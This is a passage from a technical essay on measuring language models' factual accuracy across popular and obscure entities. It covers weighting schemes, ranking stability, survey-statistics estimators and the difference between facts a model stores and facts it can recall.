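Multiple choice makes the drop look smaller, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right. If models either know the answer or pick an option at random, the gap in knowledge is 4/3 of the gap in scores, or about 10 points for GPT-4o and 19 for Llama-3 8B.

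The researchers also ran a stricter second round for cases where a model was right but unsure, or wrong but confident. The model had to judge each of the four options as true or false, and got credit only if all four judgments were correct. GPT-4o's scores fell to 79.9% for popular entities and 55.9% for obscure ones, a gap of 24 points. Part of the increase in the gap comes from the scoring rule. If errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 95% of the time gets all four right about 81% of the time, while one at 85% does so only about 52% of the time.

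Paired questions can still differ in difficulty, because one entity's name may give away its answer while the other's does not. In a sample of 200 pairs, experts found such shortcuts in 9.4% of the questions they had judged correct and well written. The design also leaves out facts that have no counterpart for a more famous entity, so the accuracy gap it measures applies only to facts that can be paired. It controls the popularity of the entity rather than of the fact. It is still the most convincing of these designs for showing that the entity itself matters.

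### Showing the whole curve

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by plotting accuracy against popularity on a logarithmic scale, using narrow bands and showing the number of questions in each. Readers can then see where a new model improved and apply their own definition of the tail.

Each point needs a confidence interval, because narrow bands contain few questions. Mallen and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 2 of 100 questions right, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%. For 12 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 7.0% to 19.8%. A band of 100 questions is therefore only just large enough to separate the example's two models at 100 monthly views.

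Some studies also leave out bands with few questions. The minimum is 40 questions in one of the PopQA plots and 500 in those of Kandpal and colleagues. This removes very noisy points, but it can also cut off the most obscure end of the curve. Merging neighboring bands or showing a wide interval keeps that evidence visible. Builders should also publish each question's relation, its popularity, and whether each model got it right, so that other researchers can redraw the bands without rerunning the models.

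## Whose average: weighting by entity, by demand or by cost

To turn the accuracies in separate popularity bands into one score, an evaluator has to decide how much each band counts. If a model answers a share aⱼ of the questions in band j correctly, the weighted mean is

θ = Σ Wⱼaⱼ

where the weights Wⱼ add up to 1. Each target population implies its own weights. If every entity counts once, Wⱼ is the band's share of all entities. If entities count by how often people ask about them, Wⱼ is the band's share of all questions asked. If they count by the cost of mistakes, Wⱼ is the band's share of the total cost that would arise if the model got everything wrong.

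### The design of Head-to-Tail

*Head-to-Tail* is a good worked example because Sun and colleagues published both the accuracy and the number of entities in each band. The test has 18,171 questions: 3,093 about films, from IMDb; 3,000 about books, from the review site Goodreads; 2,946 about academic research, from two catalogs of scholarly work; and 9,132 on all kinds of subjects, from DBpedia.

For every type of entity, the head, torso and tail each account for a third of total popularity. Popularity means votes, ratings or citations for films, books and papers, and the number of recorded facts for DBpedia entities. That number measures how thoroughly an entity is documented rather than how much attention it gets.

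The questions come from 423 templates, each about a single attribute, such as a book's author. The researchers used every template equally often for randomly drawn head, torso and tail entities, so each band supplies about a third of the questions. They left out attributes that change over time. They instructed models to answer in as few words as possible and to reply "unsure" if they didn't know. ChatGPT marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human judgment on 98% of a sample of 840.

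GPT-4 had the best overall accuracy, at 30.9%. Half of the questions come from the DBpedia domain, which therefore counts for half of the score. If the four domains counted equally, GPT-4 would score 27.5%.

### Reweighting the film scores

In the next table, the first three columns of figures are published accuracies on the film questions, and the other three are weighted means calculated from them. Of the titles in IMDb, 0.01% are in the head, 0.05% in the torso and 99.94% in the tail. Of the people, 0.48% are in the head, 1.21% in the torso and 98.31% in the tail.

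| Model | Head | Torso | Tail | Equal bands | Every title counts once | Every person counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% | 41.7% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| ChatGPT | 51.3% | 46.4% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.2% | 33.9% | 10.7% | 27.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |

With equal band weights, GPT-4 leads Llama 2 by 14 points. When every title counts once, its lead is 0.2 points, well within the margin of error for about a thousand questions per band. GPT-4 answered far more questions correctly about well-known films, but those films make up less than 0.1% of the list. Counting people instead of titles gives the head and torso a little more weight, but the lead is still only about half a point.

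The models date from 2023, so the table illustrates the effect of weights, not how current models perform. The calculation is approximate because the published film scores combine questions about titles with questions about people, and neither set of shares fits that mixture exactly.

Counting every entity once can widen a model's lead. On books in the tail, GPT-4 scored 16.9% and Llama 2 scored 3.1%. GPT-4's lead across all books is 11.0 points when the popularity bands are weighted equally and 13.5 points when every book counts once. *Beyond Questions* reports a more recent test, in which models list facts about an entity and a checker looks for support for each one. The checker confirmed 69% of GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular entities and 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's, a gap of 32 points. For the most popular entities, the gap was 14 points. Giving more weight to obscure entities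 would therefore increase GPT-5.4's lead.

### Why equal bands resemble demand

Weighting the bands equally in this test comes close to weighting by demand, because each band holds a third of all votes and counts for a third of the average. The plain average is therefore a first approximation of how well a model handles the films people care about.

It is only approximate because the researchers gave every entity within a band the same chance of being drawn. In their illustration, the torso consists of three entities with popularity scores of 4, 2 and 2. If a model knows only the most popular of the three, its accuracy weighted by popularity is 50%, but an even draw gives 33%. GPT-4 also did better on the more popular film subjects within the real head band, scoring 59.3% on all head questions about films and 63.5% on the tenth of them with the most popular subjects.

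People also ask about some attributes more often than others. Sun and colleagues recalculated the scores using only attributes that users are more likely to ask about. GPT-4's accuracy on books rose from 21.3% to 39.1%. On academic questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 11.2%, while Llama 2's fell from 9.8% to 4.5%. IMDb votes are also only a proxy for how often people ask about a film, since people may vote for a film without ever having a question about it.

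### Between the two extremes

Researchers who study how well software serves different languages have also had to choose whether to weight languages by their number of speakers or count each of the world's roughly 6,500 languages once. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) covers both options with a single parameter, τ, by giving a language with n speakers a weight proportional to n^τ. Setting τ = 1 weights languages by their number of speakers, and τ = 0 weights them all equally.

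The same formula works for films if n is the number of votes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every title has the average number of votes for its band. At τ = 0.5, halfway between demand and equal weights, the tail still gets 97% of the weight because it has so many more titles than the other bands. GPT-4 then scores 12.4% and Llama 2 scores 11.5%. An evaluator who picks τ = 0.5 as a compromise will therefore mostly measure the tail rather than get a score halfway between the extremes.

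### When two models change places

The difference between two models' weighted scores is the weighted average of their differences in each band. A model that leads in every band therefore stays ahead whatever the weights, but if each model leads in at least one band, the choice of weights can put either one first.

GPT-4 leads Llama 2 in all three film bands, so reweighting can shrink its lead but never reverse it. Reweighting can reverse the order of ChatGPT and Llama 2, because ChatGPT is about 12 points ahead in the head and torso while Llama 2 is 4.3 points ahead in the tail. Llama 2 comes out ahead when the tail has more than 74% of the weight and the head and torso split the rest equally. ChatGPT leads only when τ is above about 0.8.

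The 4.3-point difference in the tail is too large to be chance, but part of it may reflect how readily each model guesses. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer to 11.8% of tail questions about films, and Llama 2 did so for 44.9%.

Whether reweighting changes the ranking of models depends largely on how close their original scores are. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models how urgently patients needed care, on a scale from monitoring at home to going immediately to an emergency department. Half of the 527 clear cases were emergencies. Giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy but reversed the order of only about 6 of the 66 pairs of models. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last. The original scores ranged from 53% to 85%, so most gaps were too wide for the new weights to close.

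The middle of the ranking was less stable. When the researchers left out the cases from Reddit, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth, although its accuracy barely changed, from 78.0% to about 77.8%, judging by the published scores for each source. It fell because five models just below it had done worse on the Reddit cases than on the others, so their scores rose when those cases were removed.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether models with close scores keep their order when some questions are removed. On five widely used benchmarks, they looked for questions that favor one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, over other models of equal ability. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least favoritism, keeping the original mix of subjects and difficulty. Only 2.5% to 4.2%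 of all pairs from different families changed order, but 31% to 47% of pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other did.

Some of those reversals come from using half as many questions. On four of the benchmarks, random halves with the same mix reversed 11% to 25% of the close pairs, so selecting by favoritism added 17 to 29 percentage points, but it added nothing on the fifth. A lead of less than a point is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even when a test has thousands of questions.

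### How far the weights move

More extreme changes in the weights reverse the order of more pairs of models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. The leader under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

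These figures would be lower on a leaderboard with fewer models, because among thousands of entries several are likely to be nearly tied for first place, and a small change can reorder them. The choice of tests also matters more than their weights. The best selection of four tests has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, while the worst has 0.76.

Sha and Zhao also derive a limit on how well one average can represent two tests. If the scores on the tests have correlation ρ across models, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Equal weights on standardized scores reach that limit. In a group of 188 mostly well-known models, MATH has a correlation of −0.64 with MuSR, a reasoning test, so the limit is 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation is about +0.5 and the limit is 0.87. An average that fairly summarizes a large, varied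 population of models can therefore be a poor summary of a buyer's shortlist.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) used a language model to label each question by subject in *BenchHub*, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks. The researchers then tested 15 open models on about 33,000 of the English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science and the art and sports category.

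That comparison puts all the weight on one subject, then all of it on another. More realistic mixtures had smaller effects. The researchers built 1,000-question tests in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and in the proportions of two existing benchmarks. On average, a model's English accuracy varied by 3.4 points across the four mixtures, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores but not to eliminate a 14-point gap.

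Building a test for a specific use can still change which model comes first. For a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on a test built from legal, reasoning and open-ended questions, while Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B came first on the test balanced by subject. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the same model came first on both the test built for that use and the balanced test, though some of the models below it changed.

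### The case for demand weights

Weighting by demand suits a test of how well a system serves its users. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, weights languages by number of speakers because its aim is to measure benefit to people.

One objection to weighting by demand is that demand depends partly on the model. Suppose users ask 800 questions about famous things, of which the model gets 90% right, and 200 about obscure things, of which it gets 20% right. Its score is 76%. If half of the users with obscure questions then stop asking them, the score rises to 82%, although the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, evaluators can take the weights from a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as search logs, or fix them in a base year, as statistical agencies do for price indexes.

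Weighting by demand also means that small groups barely affect the average. A model could fail everyone who asks about a small town's schools and still get almost the same score. Weighting by number of speakers has the same effect on small languages, which is one reason to publish more than one average. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks language technology worldwide, reports scores weighted by speakers alongside scores that count languages equally, and separately measures how evenly performance is spread.

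### The case for equal weights

Counting every fact once measures how much of a body of knowledge the model holds, regardless of who is asking or which topics are popular. It also suits some practical decisions. Sun and colleagues asked whether language models could replace knowledge graphs, and a replacement for a database has to contain the entries that people rarely look up.

A model's average over titles depends on how long the list is. IMDb's list includes short films and television series, and most of its titles have very few votes. If the site deleted every title with fewer than ten votes, the average could rise sharply. Because 99.94% of the weight is on the tail, the average also barely reflects what the model knows about films that a typical user would recognize.

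An evaluator can limit the list with a rule stated in advance, such as all feature films with at least 1,000 votes. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but readers can see it and ask for the result under another one. Equal weights are harder to defend when the list is whatever a database contained on the day of the test.

### The case for cost weights

Neither popularity nor the number of facts reflects what happens when an answer is wrong. Cost weights do, and they can overturn a clear lead in accuracy. In the medical test from Linzmayer and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right level of urgency in 85.3% of clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.3%. But the two models made different kinds of mistakes:

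| Model | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if "not urgent enough" costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 14.8 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 20.7 | 30.7 |

The last two columns show invented costs per 100 cases, based on the published error rates. Sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time and money, but telling someone who is having a heart attack to wait may kill them. If the second kind of mistake is five times as bad as the first, Gemini is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

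A hospital can often choose between the two models without knowing whether advice that is not urgent enough is three, five or fifty times as bad as advice that is too urgent. The models come out equal when it is about 2.3 times as bad, so the hospital only has to decide whether its own ratio is above or below 2.3, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure. Using plain accuracy doesn't avoid the judgment, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

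Costs also break the near-tie on obscure films. GPT-4 and Llama 2 were right about equally often in the tail, but GPT-4 was wrong on 14.7% of the questions and Llama 2 on 44.9%. Anyone who would rather hear "unsure" than a false answer should prefer GPT-4. (For dangerous knowledge, the harm comes from right answers, so the costs attach to those instead.)

When users disagree about weights, an evaluator can let them choose. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface for LMArena, a popular chatbot leaderboard, in which users set weights for groups of prompts and see how the ranking changes. This approach requires the evaluator to publish results for each group, because readers cannot apply new weights to an overall average alone.

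### Weighting questions by welfare

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) extends cost weighting to account for how AI companies respond to a test. It treats a benchmark as an incentive. The designer publishes a weight for each question, and a company then spends money improving its answers where that raises its score most cheaply.

With only one question, let w be the social value of improving it, v its weight in the benchmark, x how much improvement each unit of weight brings about, s the random variation in results, and r how much the company dislikes risk. The designer maximizes the value of the improvement minus the cost of effort and of risk:

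xwv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = w × x / (x + rs)

The best weight is therefore the social value, reduced when improvement is expensive or results are noisy. For example, suppose questions about drug doses and rare diseases are equally valuable (w = 1) and both have rs = 1. If x is 4 for doses and 1 for rare diseases, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5.

Knowledge tests are usually meant to measure how much valuable knowledge a model has, and to do that, an evaluator should give doses and rare diseases the same weight. Giving rare diseases a lower weight makes sense only if the purpose is to guide investment. A score designed to guide investment will understate the importance of whatever is hard to improve if readers treat it as a measure of knowledge.

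Haupt and colleagues applied the idea to a standard set of multiple-choice questions that includes MMLU. They based social value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with, and used a language model to match each question to five kinds of work. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by relevance, were to kinds of work where workers wanted AI both to take over tasks and to help with them. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions ranked below at least one general-knowledge question on both preferences.

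That last result is weaker than it seems, because all but eight of the 317 questions ranked below another one in this way. Eight questions drawn at random would include no mathematics about a quarter of the time. The general-knowledge questions' higher scores across the whole range of both preferences are better evidence.

The choice of whose welfare to count also matters, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students, scientists and safety. For example, a parent checking a child's medicine has a stake in the dose questions even if no worker wants help with them. The researchers also estimated the cost of improvement and the random variation from small models, with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, and did not calculate a final set of weights. For now, the method can flag questions that look like poor targets, but it cannot supply the weights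 for a knowledge score.

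## How many questions a weighted estimate needs

The mix of questions in a test rarely matches whatever weights the evaluator chooses. Survey statisticians correct this kind of mismatch by weighting the answers, and they have formulas for how much this reduces precision.

### Dividing by the chance of selection

The standard correction comes from a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of question i, yᵢ be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not, and N be the number of questions on the frame. The estimated accuracy is

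(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the questions in the test. Dividing by πᵢ is the same as multiplying by the design weight.

Suppose a frame has five questions, A to E, and the model knows only A and B, so its true accuracy is 40%. The builder always includes A, which is about somebody famous, and draws one of the other four at random. A has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 4. Four tests are possible, all equally likely:

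| Test | Correct answers | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | 100% | (1 + 4)/5 = 100% |
| A and C | A | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| A and D | A | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| A and E | A | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Average of the four | | 62.5% | 40% |

The plain average is 22.5 points too high because A makes up half of every test but only a fifth of the frame. The weighted estimate is right on average, though no single test this small gives exactly the right value. A question with inclusion probability π appears in a share π of the possible tests and adds y/π each time, so its average contribution is y, whatever π is.

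The formula can give absurd results when the number of questions drawn is itself random. If each of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the test, the builder expects 100 but might get 115. A model that answers 104 of those correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1,040/1,000, or 104%. The ratio form avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N:

Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

This gives 104/115, or 90.4%. The ratio is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks quickly as the test grows. If facts also differ in importance, the evaluator multiplies each term in both sums by the importance weight vᵢ.

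### The cost of unequal weights

A few heavily weighted questions can dominate an estimate, making it less precise than the number of questions suggests. The usual measure of this loss is the statistician Leslie Kish's approximation of the design effect. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a CRAN guide for users of the R programming language, gives it as 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted random questions that would be as precise. The effective sample size also equals (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each question's weight.

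*Head-to-Tail* has 3,093 film questions, or 1,031 per band if the split is exactly equal. The head, torso and tail hold 0.01%, 0.05% and 99.94% of titles. When every title counts once, nearly all the weight falls on the tail questions, so the effective sample size is about 1,030 and the other 2,062 questions hardly affect the result. The 95% margin of error for GPT-4's score of 10.9% is about 1.9 points, compared with 1.1 points for 3,093 titles drawn at random.

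A random draw of 1,000 titles has the opposite problem, since it would include on average only 0.1 from the head and 0.5 from the torso. The next table applies Kish's formula to both designs, using the expected number of titles in each band.

| How the builder draws 3,093 questions | Effective size if every title counts once | Effective size if each band counts for a third |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each band | About 1,030 | 3,093 |
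| Titles at random | 3,093 | About 2 |

The equal split loses at most two-thirds of its effective size under any weighting of the three bands, while the random draw can lose almost all of it. This is the main reason to stratify a test that will be used for more than one purpose.

Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally within every band. *deffK*, the manual page for an R function that computes it, warns against using the formula where unequal weights are more efficient than equal ones. This happens when results are more predictable in some bands than in others, so a few questions are enough in the more predictable bands.

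### Dividing questions among the bands

Statisticians once favored samples built to look like a miniature of the population. According to The Survey Statistician (2023), Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed the benefits of drawing at random within strata instead. Neyman's rule for dividing a fixed number of questions among strata is

nₕ ∝ Wₕ × Sₕ

where nₕ is the number of questions for stratum h, Wₕ is its share of the total weight, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of results within it. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy a, Sₕ is √(a(1 − a)). This is 0.5 when accuracy is 50%, 0.3 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.1 when it is 1% or 99%. If costs differ, the builder also divides by the square root of the cost per question, as GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistics office, explains. If checking an answer about an obscure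 film costs four times as much, the tail should get half as many questions as it otherwise would, relative to the other bands.

With GPT-4's film scores and equal costs, the rule takes about 3,090 of the 3,093 questions from the tail if every title counts once. If each band counts for a third, it takes 1,169 from the head, 1,183 from the torso and 741 from the tail. Compared with equal thirds, this second split would save only about 4% of the questions, because Sₕ changes little unless accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A builder who plans to test many models with different accuracies therefore loses little by splitting the questions equally.

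The rule also requires knowing Sₕ before testing the model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate it with a smaller model. The small model answers every question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varies. They then test the larger model on a random sample from each group, sampling a larger share of the questions in groups where the small model's answers vary more. On four exam-style benchmarks, this matched the precision of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer expert-checked answers, or 22.9% fewer on average. For example, on a cleaned version of MMLU, 144 questions gave the same precision as 200 chosen by simple random sampling.

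Grouping the questions accounts for part of this. In one set of runs, sampling the same fraction of every group reduced the squared error to 91.4% of that from simple random sampling, and the approximate Neyman rule reduced it to 83.7%. The exact rule, which requires knowing the results in advance, reduced it to 82.8%. The approximate rule's own contribution is uncertain, because a version of the formula that samples every group at almost the same rate still reduced the error to 87.6%.

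A poor choice of small model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, since the draw within each group is random and the weights correct for the different sampling rates. Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own chance of selection, based on the small model's uncertainty. This did no better than simple random sampling. When the small model was sure of an answer and the larger one was not, the question had a low chance of selection and therefore a very large weight.

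*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Neyman's rule with costs to rank 304 models on Chinese-language tasks. It tests each model on 5% of every stratum to estimate Sₕ, then allocates the remaining questions. Compared with running every question, this cut the cost from $69,000 to $20,700, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the full one. The comparison does not show how much a plain random sample would have saved. A small first round is also risky for obscure facts. If a model gets all 20 of its first questions in a stratum wrong, the estimated Sₕ is zero and the rule assigns no more questions to that stratum, even though the model may know a few of the facts in it.

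### Questions that come in groups

Ordinary error bars assume that each question provides independent evidence. Questions that share an entity, a source page or a template often don't. The 117 SimpleQA questions about founding dates in Colombia are an extreme case.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) used results from Anthropic's models to calculate standard errors that allow for such clusters. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratios.

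| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |

For clusters of equal size m, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If a knowledge test has ten questions on each of 300 entities and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 3,000 questions give about as much precision as 1,070 independent ones. Asking 100 questions per entity raises the total to 30,000, but the equivalent number of independent questions rises only to about 1,440. No number of questions about the same 300 entities can raise it above 1,500, so adding entities is far more effective.

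Whether templates count as clusters depends on the target population. If the evaluator only wants to know about birthplaces, directors and capitals, and the test covers all three, these relations are strata and add no extra uncertainty. If they stand in for hundreds of other relations, they are clusters, and the test has a sample of only three clusters.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would cut it by half. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors. According to its documentation, the statistics are decades old, but evaluations have lacked a standard tool for them.

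Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both take the same test. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variance, the variance of the difference between their scores is half what it would be if they took separate tests. A test too small to measure either model's accuracy well may therefore still show which model is better.

### Using predictions for the untested questions

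Miller's error bars are for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Kawano and colleagues instead treat the evaluation set as a finite population and estimate performance on that set alone, so sampling error falls to zero once the evaluator has tested the model on every question in the set.

This approach fits prediction-powered inference, a popular method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. The evaluator averages the predictions over the whole set, then adds the average error found on a random sample with reliable labels:

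estimate = average prediction + average of (true result − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a marking model passes 40% of 10,000 answers. People mark a random 500 of them and pass 37%, while the model passes 42% of the same 500. The model is therefore 5 points too generous on the sample, and subtracting this from 40% gives an estimate of 35%. If the people and the model disagree on 9% of the answers, the standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the human marks alone. Reaching 1.3 points with human marks alone would take more than 800 extra marks.

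Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. A newer version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor that shrinks toward zero when the predictions are poor. It matches another survey method, the generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallels.

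Adjusting for poor predictions can keep them from making an estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using a random 10% of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 points without predictions. It rose to 10.6 points when they used a mathematics model's right and wrong answers to predict phi-4's, but was only 8.0 points when they adjusted for poor predictions.

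Mozer also warns against applying one overall correction to groups in which the predictions have different errors, so each popularity band needs its own correction. If a marking model's scores are 2 points too high on popular facts and 8 points too high on obscure ones, a single correction leaves the estimated gap between the two bands 6 points too small, however many answers people check.

### Bands with few questions

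Separate corrections leave each band with fewer questions to support its estimate. Small area estimation, which government statisticians developed for places with few survey respondents, combines a group's own result with a prediction from the other groups. In the Fay–Herriot model, a standard version, the weight on the group's own result is

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where d is the sampling variance of that result and σ² is how much groups typically differ from their predictions. Suppose a model answers 10 of 20 questions about river mouths correctly, but its results on other relations predict 20%. With a standard error of 11 points for its own result and a typical difference of 8 points between groups and their predictions, γ is about 0.34, and the combined estimate is about 30%.

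In the phi-4 test, combining groups in this way with no other information lowered the typical error only from 8.2 points to 8.0. Adding how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, and grouping related task types, lowered it to 5.9. Doubling the sample without any of these methods lowered it to 5.6, so the methods reduced the error nearly as much as 932 more questions did. But if a model in a knowledge test really has learned a lot about river mouths, combining groups pulls its score on that relation toward its scores on the others and partly hides the exception.

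### What weights cannot repair

All of these methods require knowing each question's chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge, using PRISM, a set of 68,371 chatbot responses that users rated from 1 to 100. Users rated the responses they chose to continue with 81.7 on average, and the others 54.1. The researchers sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, then analyzed the sample as if it were random.

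This selection is mild. The correlation between a response's rating and whether it entered a 5% sample is about 0.03, but the published rates and ratings imply an average about 4 points too low. As with coverage error, a larger sample does not remove the bias. Prediction-powered inference does not help either, because the model's predicted ratings differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while users' ratings differed by 28.

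Weights could correct this sample because the researchers set the selection rates. An evaluator who collects questions from user complaints would have to guess the rates.

No weight can be calculated for a question that had no chance of being selected. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. They cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Their predictions of code correctness were off by 1.1% on average, but the method assumes that every kind of prompt in the new benchmark could also have appeared in the old one. Similarly, if quiz writers never ask about village mayors, no reweighting of quiz questions can estimate a model's accuracy on that topic.

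In PopQA, subjects that never appeared in the builders' text sample had no chance of selection. Their absence probably matters far more than the unequal chances among the other subjects. If the popularity filter used simple counts, every subject with any chance of passing it had at least a 75% chance. The weights for that step would then range only from 1 to 1.33, and applying them would hardly change a model's score.

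## Not knowing, not recalling and not answering

A model can fail to answer a question correctly because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but cannot recall it for that question, or because it declines to answer. Plain accuracy treats these failures alike, although they need different remedies. The mix of failures also changes with popularity, so a model may fail on popular and obscure subjects for different reasons as well as at different rates.

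### Errors about famous and obscure subjects

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 statements built from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change means the wrong answer came from something the model associates with the subject, such as Chicago for Obama. A small change means the subject's name made little difference, as when the model gives Portland for somebody it has no information about.

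| Subject's page views | Correct | Error from an association | Error without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Errors from associations rise from about 1% of all errors in the lowest band to 29% in the highest. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers set the cutoff at the average change for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so some errors counted in the last column probably came from associations too.

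The two kinds of error respond differently to training. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse instead of making errors, it did so in 82% of the cases without an association but only 33% of those with one. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may therefore remove many errors about obscure subjects and leave most of the confusions about famous ones.

### WikiProfile

An error about an obscure subject doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon and colleagues, introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to separate facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts.

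One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions give the model the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model has to continue the text, and in the other it has to answer a direct question. Four more questions leave out the passage. Two of them ask for the bassist, in different words, and two name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

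Each model answers every question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are right. The model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions asked with the passage. It *knows* the fact only if it passes all four open questions asked without the passage. The researchers measured encoding only without "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes out before its answer), and knowledge both with and without it.

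They tested 13 models, including these:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The best models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, so by these definitions most of their failures are failures of recall. This is also true for rare facts, the 20% with the fewest page views. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of popular facts and 94.5% of rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it encodes and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Thinking helps more with rare facts and narrows the recall gap to 12.5 points.

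Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that Gemini knows without thinking, about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 24-point gap would shrink by only about 3 points. Earlier studies mostly attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of exposure or capacity, so this result would be an important change if it held for obscure facts generally.

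### How much the definitions contribute

The definitions themselves create a gap between the two rates, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two questions but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose encoding and recall did not differ, and a model passed each question independently, with a 95% chance for a popular fact and a 90% chance for a rare one.

| | Any one question | At least one of two | All four |
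|---|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 95% | 99.8% | 81% |
| Rare facts | 90% | 99.0% | 66% |
| Gap in points | 5 | 0.8 | 16 |

This invented model would appear to encode nearly everything and to have a serious problem recalling rare facts. A real model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the distortion is smaller than in the table.

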